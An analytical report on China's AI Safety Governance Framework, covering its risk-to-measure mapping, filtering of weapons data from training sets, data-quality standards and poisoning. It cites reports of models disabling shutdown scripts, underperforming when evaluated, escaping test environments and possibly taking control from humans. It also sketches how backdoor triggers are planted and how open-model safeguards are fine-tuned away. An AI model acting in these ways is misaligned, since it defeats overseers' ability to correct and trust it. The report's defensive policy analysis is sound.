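# The technical countermeasures in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

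## What the framework is and how it matches measures to risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published version 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 and 3.0, the current version, on 14 September 2026. All three versions begin with a catalogue of risks, followed by a chapter of technical countermeasures and then a chapter of governance measures. Technical countermeasures are steps that people who build, offer or use an AI system can take in the technology itself, such as filtering the training data or removing a feature. Governance measures are mostly work for regulators and industry bodies, such as registering powerful systems, grading risks and writing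 standards. The state news agency's notice of the latest release, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes this three-part sequence as the framework's core logic.

TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has guided work on the framework and has more power over the internet, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator. The drafters of version 3.0 included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technical Support Centre, and other research institutes and companies. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews counts 26 organisations.

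No company has to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. He added that a company that follows it voluntarily earns credit with its customers. Chinese officials also cite it as national policy. The day after the release of 3.0, the foreign ministry's spokesperson pointed to it when reporters asked about American warnings on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) names the issuer only as the Chinese government.

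Voluntary guidance like this can become binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the fullest English-language reading of 2.0, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. Both are voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft map of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the autumn of 2025. Ten days after 2.0, an open call went out for organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by using tools and other software), according to The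 Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That standard would be separate and the framework would remain voluntary, but a Chinese developer still has reason to treat the framework's clauses as early drafts of stricter requirements.

The versions differ mainly in the risks they cover. Version 1.0 covers inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. In 2.0, TC260 added derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note by a European project that follows Chinese standards, highlights two more changes. One is a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it runs. The other is that the safety guidelines now follow a system through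 its life cycle, whereas 1.0 had separate guidelines for each kind of user or developer.

Sheehan and Singer see the main substance of 2.0 in three subjects that 1.0 barely touched: models whose trained parameters anyone can download, effects on employment, and catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of human control. They think the document is written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, despite its official English translation, because TC260 launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly met. They also doubt that the Communist Party gives equal weight to all of the nearly thirty risks, since its binding AI rules have so far been driven mostly by control of political content. They describe the core of the framework as pairing specific risks with technical countermeasures. How well the pairs fit is easiest to check in 1.0,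 which is short enough that they can be counted.

### The match in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of the framework lists risks in chapter 3 and technical measures in chapter 4, while version 3.0 lists risks in chapter 2 and technical measures in chapter 3. A number such as 3.1.2 therefore refers to a risk in 1.0 and a measure in 3.0, so a clause number is ambiguous without its version.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 inherent to AI and 13 in its application. It sets out 21 technical measures, 12 for the inherent risks and nine for the application risks. The chapters on risks and technical measures use the same seven headings. The last column of the table shows the risks that, on a strict reading of the clauses, no technical measure mentions.

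| Heading in 1.0 | Risks | Measures | Risks without a measure that mentions them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | 6 | 2 | Theft of models |
| Data | 4 | 6 | Poor annotation of training data |
| AI systems | 3 | 4 | None |
| Cyberspace | 5 | 2 | Leaks by staff who enter internal data; AI-assisted cyberattacks; flaws inherited from a reused model |
| Real world | 3 | 2 | None |
| Cognition | 2 | 3 | None |
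| Ethics | 3 | 2 | Upheaval in the social order |

Data is the only heading with clearly more measures than risks, and most of its six measures restate duties under existing Chinese law to follow the rules on personal information, respect intellectual property and comply with export controls. Models and algorithms, where most of the research problems are, have only two measures. One is about explaining how a system reaches its outputs. The other is about development standards and has to cover security flaws, discrimination and robustness (how well a model keeps behaving as intended under unusual or hostile input).

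The clearest gap in the measures is the theft of a model's parameters. Risk 3.1.1(d) covers both stealing parameters and tampering with them, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Under measure 4.2.1(a), operators should protect models from interference while they run, which addresses tampering, but no measure addresses theft. Protection against interference doesn't cover theft, because a thief can copy the parameters without changing the original, then run the copy without the provider's controls.

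One of the five risks under the cyberspace heading is the use of AI for attacks, including finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, and writing malicious code and phishing emails. The two measures there, the protection against tampering just mentioned and a safeguard for sensitive data in a model's outputs, protect the AI system and the data around it, but don't address a user who turns an uncompromised model on somebody else's network. Clause 4.2.2(a), under the real-world heading, could be read to cover this case because it calls on providers to cut features that might be abused. However, it gives them little idea of what to cut, since finding a software flaw takes the same ability whether the user means to exploit it or repair it. The real-world heading also contains an inconsistency. Risk 3.2.2(c) groups cyber weapons with nuclear, biological and chemical ones, but measure 4.2.2(b),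 on tracing the end use of AI systems, gives only weapons of mass destruction as examples.

The last entry in the list of ethical risks is AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". TC260 imagines a system that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The closest measure is 4.2.4(b), emergency management and control for AI in key sectors (government departments, critical information infrastructure, and fields that directly affect public safety and health). This is a sensible precaution for a hospital, but it doesn't cover a system that misbehaves in a research laboratory or on an ordinary cloud account, and it starts only after something has gone wrong.

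Some measures appear under a different heading from the risk they address. Passing off AI output as human work is listed as a cyberspace risk, but the remedy, labelling, is among the measures for AI systems. Made-up answers are an inherent risk of models, but the clause on detecting untruthful outputs is under cognition. Help with weapons is a real-world risk, but keeping weapons data out of training, which is part of the answer, is a data measure. This isn't an error, since one measure can serve several risks. According to its opening, chapter 4 sets out measures by field (training data, computing infrastructure, models, products, scenarios of use), not for each risk. The governance chapter also has other tools, such as registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, so the shortfall is partly by design. Even so, a developer who reads about a risk in chapter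 3 will sometimes have to search all of chapter 4 for a measure, and will find none for model theft.

Version 2.0 narrowed the gap on loss of control but did little to close the one on misuse of open models. Sheehan and Singer report that it answers loss of control in extreme situations with mechanisms "such as circuit breakers and one-click control." Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the misuse of open models, but the only countermeasure they found was a call to better assess how flaws spread from a base model to models derived from it. They called that unsatisfying, and it is hard to disagree, because such assessment addresses flaws that spread by accident, not criminals who deliberately retrain a downloaded model.

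### The arrangement in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides its technical chapter into countermeasures against inherent risks, application risks and derivative risks. These sections take up about two, three and one pages of the Chinese text respectively. An appendix on managing the risks of agents is about nine pages long, more than the whole technical chapter, which suggests that the drafters had become more concerned about agents over the previous year. According to OhmyNews, the appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, for a person to approve its high-risk operations, and for the operator to withdraw its credentials when it is retired. The outlet compares this to managing staff through hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure.

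The framework now lists 17 inherent risks, up from 13 in version 1.0. Seven concern data, including flaws in synthetic data (training material generated by an AI system). The theft of model weights, which are the trained parameters, has moved to the risks of computing facilities. Cyberattacks have their own heading, which covers three risks: AI lets unskilled people mount complex attacks, defences built on fixed rules fall behind, and agents start attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

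The framework's treatment of loss of control has changed the most. Version 1.0 listed it last among three ethical risks and treated it as a matter for the future, while version 3.0 includes it in all three classes of risk. Inherent risks include models that break rules to finish a task, deceive their evaluators or refuse instructions. Application risks include agents whose goals an attacker hijacks or whose plans drift from what the user meant. Derivative risks include AI that escapes human control altogether. For the inherent risks, TC260 cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself, at a pace and in directions that people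 may fail to foresee.

Engineering can do less about derivative risks than about any other class. According to SESEC, this class in version 2.0 includes job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, and threats to education and innovation. In version 3.0 it covers effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms, as well as the possible escape of AI from human control. To keep AI under human control at all times, Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with laws. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 serve the same purpose. Technical measures can do little about most of the other risks. Engineers can reduce the electricity a training run uses, but they can't modify a model to find work for the translators it has displaced or to keep schoolchildren writing their own essays. Ministries, employers and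 schools can act on those problems, and their tools belong in the governance chapter. It is therefore unsurprising that the technical chapter spends only a page on derivative risks.

### Three tests for a clause

Having a measure for each risk shows only that TC260 considered the risks. What a developer can do with a measure depends on how the clause is worded, which three tests help to judge. A clause is specific if it names an action, feasible if current methods can carry out that action, and testable if an outsider could establish both that the developer did it and that it worked. Establishing that it worked is usually harder, because an inspector can confirm that a filter ran without learning whether it caught what it should have.

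Clause 4.1.1(b) of version 1.0 does poorly. It says that "secure development standards should be established and implemented" through design, research, deployment and maintenance, to remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and to improve robustness. Developers decide what their standards contain, so the clause is easy to satisfy. An auditor could check that a standard exists, and perhaps look at records of people following it. But she could not tell whether the company had removed as many flaws as possible, because nobody knows how many there were, and the clause doesn't set a level of remaining flaws at which a developer fails. A careful company and a careless one could both truthfully report that they comply. The clause would be much more useful if it cited a published standard. TC260 may well have intended this, since writing standards is its job, but the clause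 in version 1.0 doesn't cite one.

Clause 4.1.2(c) of the same version does better. It says developers should select training data strictly and exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The action is clear, and so, roughly, is the data to exclude, although people will disagree about what counts as "sensitive" where weapons science overlaps with ordinary chemistry and biology. Developers know how to filter text. An auditor with access to the data could search it for material that should have been removed. Without that access, she could only question the finished model, which is weaker evidence because a model that declines to answer may still contain the knowledge. The clause therefore passes the first test, broadly passes the second, and passes the third if the company gives the inspector access to the data.

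Three days after the release of version 3.0, the state media outlet CCTV News carried an assessment by Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technical Support Centre, in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He said that compliance testing still needs work and that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the capability of safety guardrails, the controls that stop a model from producing harmful output. He also named weak coordination across fields such as data security and personal information protection as a problem.

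The remark carries some weight because Wang's centre helped draft 3.0. But it is a short comment in a news report, without detail on which tests already exist or what would count as routine. Wang described a lack of regular testing by professionals as part of compliance checks. This does not mean that nobody in China can run such tests, and a laboratory may test its own guardrails every week.

In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, said an assessment system had already been built, combining companies' self-evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The two accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true if China has decided who does the checking before it has good tools to check with. Sheehan and Singer had come to a similar view of 2.0 a year earlier. They thought its call for an AI safety assessment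 system was one of its most notable recommendations, but that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature in China and everywhere else. Until better tools exist, a company could filter its training data and repair its software as 1.0 recommends and still have no standard test to prove to a regulator that either had worked.

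## Keeping weapons knowledge out of training data

Clause 4.1.2(c) of version 1.0 covers weapons data in a single sentence. In it, TC260 asks developers to choose their training data strictly and "ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", giving missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as examples. Sheehan and Singer quote the measure from version 2.0, released a year later, in what appear to be the same words. TC260 added detail almost everywhere else in 2.0, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from a website on Chinese technology policy, compares 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual.

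TC260 rewrote its account of the risk in version 2.0. In version 1.0, it had warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use these weapons, but had not explained where a model would get the knowledge. It now names two sources, which Jiang (2025) summarises in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Developers often train models on broad datasets that may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also have retrieval tools, which search for documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. TC260 fears that extremists or terrorists could exploit both. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses. The exclusion clause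 covers only the first source, because documents retrieved after release are not training data.

TC260 writes in the preface to 3.0 that it has adjusted the technical measures again, so the wording of 1.0 and 2.0 can't be assumed to be current. The risk catalogue in 3.0 strengthens the case for a clause keeping weapons knowledge out of training data. Under risk 2.1.3(e), TC260 warns that knowledge and sensitive information from training data stay hidden in a model's parameters, and may leak if the developer hasn't made the model "forget" them or if a user coaxes them out. TC260 is describing leaks of data and personal information, but weapons knowledge could leak in the same way.

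### What "sensitive" covers

The quoted wording does not define "sensitive". The next clause in 1.0, on "sensitive personal information and important data", uses terms from Chinese data law, so a company's lawyers can look them up. Clause 4.1.2(c) has no such legal reference, and a developer could reasonably read it in two ways.

On a narrow reading, sensitive data means instructions, such as the dimensions of a bomb component, a production route for a nerve agent, or a method for making a virus spread more easily. On a broad reading, it means anything that would help a weapons programme, including reactor physics, pesticide chemistry, rocket engines and much of virology. A broad filter might remove even a popular history of the Manhattan Project, which a narrow one would keep. A company could therefore remove a small fraction of its data or a large part of several sciences, and in either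 case report that it had followed the clause.

The list of fields is also open, because TC260 introduces it with "such as". It doesn't include radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It doesn't include cyber weapons either, although TC260 put them in the same risk entry as the others. Leaving out cyber weapons may be sensible, since the same knowledge is used to attack software and to repair it, but TC260 gives no reason in the text.

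A definition would fit better in a technical standard than in the framework. China already has a relevant standard, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652), a recommended standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation issued in April 2025 and that took effect that November. It has separate requirements for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and for fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which a developer adjusts the model with narrower data. The pretraining requirements cover data collection, preprocessing and use.

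Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of the draft of that standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET explains in its introduction that safety in the draft included protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, but also censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in a poor light. A company that sorts its training text for all of this already has most of the tools it needs to filter out weapons knowledge. It is less certain that the company would put as much effort into the weapons category, because political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

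### How a filter works

Pretraining collections are too large for people to read, so a developer who wants to remove a subject normally works in stages. The first is a blocklist of terms that rarely appear outside the subject, such as the names of particular agents or processes. Searching for these terms takes very little computation. However, the blocklist also flags harmless documents, because a newspaper report on a chemical attack contains the same names as a synthesis manual. It also misses documents that use a code name, another language or a chemical formula.

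The second stage is a classifier, a smaller model that experts trained on examples of harmful and harmless documents. It scores how likely each document flagged by the blocklist is to be harmful, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. People then review a sample of the results, and the developer uses their corrections to improve the classifier. After this, the developer trains the main model on the remaining documents.

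Suppose a collection of one billion documents contains 100,000 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents it scores and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If it scored the whole collection, it would flag 95,000 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones. If a blocklist first picked out 20 million documents, including 98,000 of the harmful ones, and the classifier scored only those, it would flag 93,100 harmful documents and about 199,000 harmless ones. These invented figures illustrate why developers combine the two stages.

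| Method | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95,000 | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 93,100 | 6,900 | 199,000 |
| The same, if the classifier wrongly flags 10% | 93,100 | 6,900 | 2 million |

The classifier alone removes about a hundred harmless documents for every harmful one, because harmless documents are so much more common. Adding the blocklist cuts that loss by a factor of fifty but lets through 1,900 more harmful documents. The last row is probably closer to real conditions, because the harmless documents that reach the classifier there are hard to tell from harmful ones, such as toxicology papers, vaccine research and arms-control reports. The loss therefore falls mostly on legitimate science close to the subject. Having people review all 2.1 million documents flagged in the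 last row would take about 35,000 hours at one minute each, and the reviewers would need to understand weapons science.

A developer can adjust a filter's threshold to remove more harmful documents or keep more useful ones, but no threshold removes every harmful document and keeps every useful one. For security flaws, in clause 4.1.1(b) of 1.0, TC260 wants developers to eliminate as many "as possible". In this clause it wants them to "ensure exclusion", which no filter can do if the phrase is taken literally. Developers can carry out this clause only if TC260 means a large reduction.

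A developer who finds a gap in the filter after pretraining has to train the model again or accept the gap. Many companies don't do any pretraining and build on another company's base model, a practice that TC260 describes as common in 1.0. Such a company can filter its own fine-tuning data perfectly and still release a model that contains weapons knowledge from the base model. The clause applies to both kinds of company, although only those that pretrain can do what it describes. Synthetic data can also bring the excluded knowledge into a new training set if an unfiltered model generated it. In 3.0, TC260 lists unscreened synthetic training data as a risk, but its concern there is the quality of the resulting model.

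### Why the measure matters most for open-weight models

The usual way to stop a model from helping with weapons is to train it to refuse, which changes how it responds to requests but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also check conversations and close accounts. These protections disappear when the company releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank CFG, notes that others can fine-tune a released model to get round its safeguards and that nobody can contain it after release. TC260 likewise says in risk 2.1.1(b) of Framework 3.0 that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair every copy.

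Filtering is one of the few safeguards that still apply once someone has the model's parameters. If a model never learned a production route, an attacker can't recover it by removing refusals, and must instead find the right documents, prepare them and pay to train the model on them. The main experimental study of the idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), concludes that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models, meaning safeguards that hold up, at least to some extent, when someone deliberately retrains the model to defeat them.

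To measure how well filtering withstands later fine-tuning, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then fine-tune both on harmful text and record how much text the filtered model needs to catch up. An attacker with enough text and computing power will presumably succeed eventually, so the filter's value lies in how much more of these the attacker needs. That increase could be enough to stop a lone extremist but make little difference to a state. It may also shrink as models improve, because a more capable model may learn more from the same documents, or work out some of what the filter removed from ordinary chemistry.

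Chinese companies release many open-weight models, so the clause matters more than its one-sentence length suggests. TC260 doesn't present it as a measure for open models, but it would do more to keep a criminal from retraining one to help with weapons than the assessment of inherited flaws that version 2.0 recommends.

One objection is that filtering a model protects nobody if a comparable unfiltered one can be downloaded. This is a serious problem for voluntary guidance, since an attacker can choose the least careful developer. It is a weaker argument against filtering itself, because it applies to any safeguard that only some companies adopt, and a mandatory standard would at least cover all Chinese developers. A more practical problem is that filtering produces a collection of the most dangerous documents in the dataset, which is what an attacker would need to undo the filtering. A careful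 developer would delete that collection or guard it as closely as the model's parameters. The clause as quoted from 1.0 and 2.0 mentions neither precaution.

### When the system can look things up

Retrieval gets around training-data filtering without retraining the model. The software turns a user's question into a search of the internet or a private collection, then adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. A filtered model can still read, summarise, translate and calculate, so it may explain a paper on a subject that its developer removed from training, just as it can explain a company's internal report it has never seen. A user without a search tool can paste the document into the prompt.

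Filtering still helps when the user supplies a document to the model. The user has to find a suitable document first, and someone who already has a good manual gains less from the model. A filtered model also lacks the background knowledge needed to notice an error or fill in a missing step, though this matters less when the document is more complete. In the preface to 3.0, TC260 points to advances in long-context memory and tool use. Both make the problem worse, because a system can now take in many documents at once and an agent can keep searching until it finds what is missing.

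The provider of a hosted service can filter search results much as it would filter training data. It can block certain sites, check passages before they reach the model and watch for suspicious sequences of queries. Clause 4.2.2(a) of version 1.0, on cutting features that users might abuse, could cover some of these measures. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or document collection without anyone checking what it retrieves. Retrieval is therefore hardest to control in open-weight models, which are also the models for which filtering training data is most valuable.

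Retrieval also weakens the objection that filtering harms science. A vaccine laboratory has lawful access to the virology papers it needs and can give them to a filtered model. The model would be less fluent in virology than one trained on the whole literature, but it would still be of some use.

### Biology and nuclear weapons

TC260 puts nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles in one clause, but lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to building some of these weapons than others. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and which only large industrial plants can produce. A model couldn't provide either material, even if it could recite every published fact about bomb design. Governments also keep the most useful design details secret, so public text should contain few of them. A nuclear filter therefore takes fairly little work,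 removes little ordinary science if the developer draws it narrowly, and probably prevents little.

Materials are less of an obstacle in biology. Much of the equipment is the same as in ordinary laboratories, and living agents can reproduce. Practical skill still matters, and reading doesn't easily replace it, but knowledge is a larger share of what a would-be attacker lacks. That knowledge is in open journals, because most people who study how a pathogen infects cells are trying to stop it. Excluding it from training data would do more good in biology but also more harm, since the filter would have to remove some of the literature that doctors and vaccine researchers use. Chemical weapons seem to be somewhere in between, as large civilian industries make or use some dangerous substances.

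Developers have treated biology as the more urgent case. During 2025, three leading AI companies released new models with stronger safeguards because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The arms-control community is considering nuclear and biological weapons together. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss how AI may affect both (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). But a single filtering rule would not suit all four fields well. A standard could reasonably define "sensitive" narrowly for nuclear weapons and, for biology, use a list that specialists revise as the research changes.

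### Checking without seeing the data

The most direct check is to search the dataset itself, but companies have good reasons to refuse access, since their choice of data is a trade secret and some of the data is personal. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 of the framework that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models.

That leaves an auditor with the finished model. *Deep Ignorance* includes a prompt for turning a scientific document into a multiple-choice exam on technical knowledge that is likely to be unique to that document. Such questions suit an audit because a model that answers them well has probably been trained on the document or something close to it. With 200 questions and four options each, guessing gives about 50 correct answers, and chance would rarely move the score by more than about 12 either way. A score of 80 would be strong evidence that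 the filter had failed, but a score of 52 would be much weaker evidence that it had worked, because the auditor may have chosen the wrong documents or the model may have held back, as some models in the reports that TC260 cites did when they noticed an evaluation.

An auditor who can modify the model can learn more by fine-tuning it on harmless material until it stops refusing, then asking again. If weapons knowledge appears, it was already in the model. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so the clause is easier to check for open models than for closed ones.

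She could also test the filter by having the company run her own documents through it, some harmful and some merely close to the subject, and report which ones it removed. *Deep Ignorance* also has a prompt for rewriting a scientific document as a graduate lecture, and a careful auditor would include versions like that, because they present the same facts in a different style. The test would give her the rates of missed and wrongly removed documents without her seeing the training data. It wouldn't prove that the company had used the same filter on the whole dataset. For that she would need records of where the data came from and what the company did to it, and TC260 lists the lack of such records as a risk in 3.0.

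METR (2025), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, also lists filtering as a safety mitigation in an example framework for developers, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Under it, a developer also evaluates how well its mitigations work against the risk it has measured, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. TC260 could similarly set a maximum share of documents that filtering may miss in each weapons field. This would make it easier to tell whether a company had met the clause, which currently neither defines "sensitive" nor gives a way to measure exclusion.

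## Preventing poisoned, unlawful and poor-quality training data

Besides the clause on weapons data, version 1.0 of the framework has five clauses on data. Four mostly restate existing law on personal information and users' rights over it (4.1.2(a)), intellectual property (b), sensitive personal information and "important data" (d), and cross-border data and export controls (f).

In Clause 4.1.2(e), which is closer to a technical instruction, TC260 wants developers to use "truthful, precise, objective, and diverse training data from legitimate sources" and to promptly filter out ineffective, wrong and biased data. The wording comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which have been binding since August 2023 and already require providers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Clause 4.2.4(a), one of the measures on ethical risks,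 adds that developers should filter training data to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and similar traits.

Engineers can't apply the four adjectives directly, because nobody can establish whether a billion web pages are truthful, and many of those pages are novels, opinion columns or advertisements. Version 1.0 also has no measure that names data poisoning, the planting of material in training data to make a model misbehave. It lists poisoning and improper content in the same risk entry, but clause (e) addresses only improper content. Version 3.0 lists poisoning separately in its risk catalogue. Developers have to consult the national standards for numbers and procedures.

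### From adjectives to percentages

In February 2024, half a year before the framework, TC260 published the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC describes it as the benchmark for the security assessment that the Interim Measures require. It has since become the basis for a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), or GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. GB/T standards are only recommended, but TC260 wrote this one to support the official filing of services that can influence public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has a strong reason to meet it.

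Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, the provider assesses a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider doesn't collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples each source again and excludes it from training if it exceeds the same limit. The provider then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, manual spot checks or other methods. Finally, an assessor from the company or a third party samples the filtered data.

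| Check in GB/T 45654 | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random, size not fixed | No more than 5% unlawful content |
| Finished data, read by people | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% clean |
| Finished data, scanned by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Origin of data the company collected itself | At least 1,000 items | Every item has a collection record |
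| Personal information | At least 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for all of it |

The 5% limit is in the body of the standard, but the pass rates and sample sizes are in an annex of reference methods. They therefore have a weaker status, although assessors have no other figures to use.

A random sample of 4,000 is large enough to check a collection of a billion documents, because the precision of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the collection. The hand check allows 160 bad items in 4,000, or 4%. If 5% of the whole collection were bad, the sample would contain about 200 bad items on average, and the collection would pass by luck only about once in 500 attempts. If 3% were bad, it would fail by luck less than once in 1,000. Chance has much effect on the result only when the share of bad items is very close to 4%.

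### Annotation

Annotators attach labels or sample answers to the examples a model learns from. An annotator might write a polite refusal to a request for pirated software, or mark that refusal as better than a list of download links. Under the Interim Measures, providers already had to write clear annotation rules, train annotators and spot-check their work. The details are in GB/T 45674, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025).

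TC260 separates functional annotation, which teaches the model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. People spot-check each functional batch, relabel it if they find inaccuracies and discard the whole batch if they find unlawful content. A reviewer must approve every safety item, and the organisers discard the batch if more than 5% of its items fail. TC260 also recommends that safety items make up at least 3% of the total, with at least 200 for each risk. For the 31 risks in GB/T 45654, that comes to at least 6,200 items.

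Some of the rules protect against sabotage, and TC260 names poisoning among the problems the standard is meant to address. Reviewers can't check items they wrote themselves. The company must log every correction, with both annotators' names, the old and new text and the times, and must withdraw access from people who leave. These are ordinary office controls that an assessor can check from rosters and logs. They are practical because people handle annotated data item by item, which nobody can do with text collected from the web.

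### What counts as clean

Under GB/T 45654, clean training data contains none of 29 listed kinds of content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, damage to the national image, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy. Providers can search text for most of the first two groups with a keyword list, which has at least 10,000 entries in the reference methods and which they update weekly.

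This covers unlawful data far better than poor-quality data. A page with the wrong boiling point for ethanol passes, as does a badly translated manual. The companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652, requires an assessment of truthfulness but sets no method or pass mark. It is stricter about fine-tuning data, which the provider checks for incorrect knowledge. If another AI system generated the data, the provider also records that system's provider and version and assesses the risk that made-up answers will mislead the new model. This partly addresses the risk from synthetic data that TC260 lists in version 3.0.

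The diversity of training data can in theory be measured. GB/T 45654 calls for several sources for each language and each type of data, and for a reasonable mix of Chinese and foreign sources. Under GB/T 45652, every source must also supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this allows no more than 100 sources of Chinese text. Since GB/T 45654 counts a web domain as a source, an ordinary crawl of millions of domains would fail. Developers presumably count the whole crawl as one source, but the 1% minimum is then a very weak measure of diversity.

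Bias is even harder to detect. The checks look for discriminatory content, meaning passages that insult or demean a group. A model trained on a collection with no such passages can still learn that nurses are women and engineers are men if most of the sentences describe them that way. To find this bias, an auditor would have to measure patterns across the collection or test the finished model, and the 96% and 98% pass rates do neither.

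Outsiders can find signs of common bad content in training data without seeing the data. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and developers usually build the list of tokens from strings that occur often in a large body of text, so junk phrases on the list suggest junk in the text. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) cites a Tsinghua University study that used this method and found that up to 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models was polluted, with the problem persisting in GPT-5. The figure is weak evidence of the share of polluted text, since a string needs only to be frequent to get onto the list. The check is still useful because it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

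In the preface to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET questions whether anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures, such as excluding copyrighted works without explicit permission, while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Lin (2025), by contrast, argues in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation* that regulation is part of the reason Chinese training data is scarce, low in quality and scattered. He proposes an exemption from intellectual property rules and a policy of lenient entry and strict exit. If lenient entry and strict exit means judging a model mainly by what it produces, it is a reasonable way to deal with unlawful content, because GB/T 45654 also has tests for generated answers. It would not work for poisoned data, which may have no visible effect until someone exploits it.

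### How poisoning works

In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that contaminated training data was a fundamental challenge to AI safety. Zou (2025) reports in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* that the ministry was concerned about false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints in the sources that AI systems draw on. Most of this is ordinary bad content, which can be present without anyone having planted it to harm a model.

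GB/T 45652 describes two forms of deliberate poisoning. An attacker can add large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make the whole model worse, or add a little data with a particular feature to cause wrong outputs only in particular cases. The second form creates a backdoor. The attacker chooses a rare phrase as a trigger, writes documents in which the phrase comes just before the behaviour he wants, and publishes them where developers are likely to collect text. During training, the model learns to connect the phrase with the behaviour. It behaves normally on every input without the phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably see nothing wrong.

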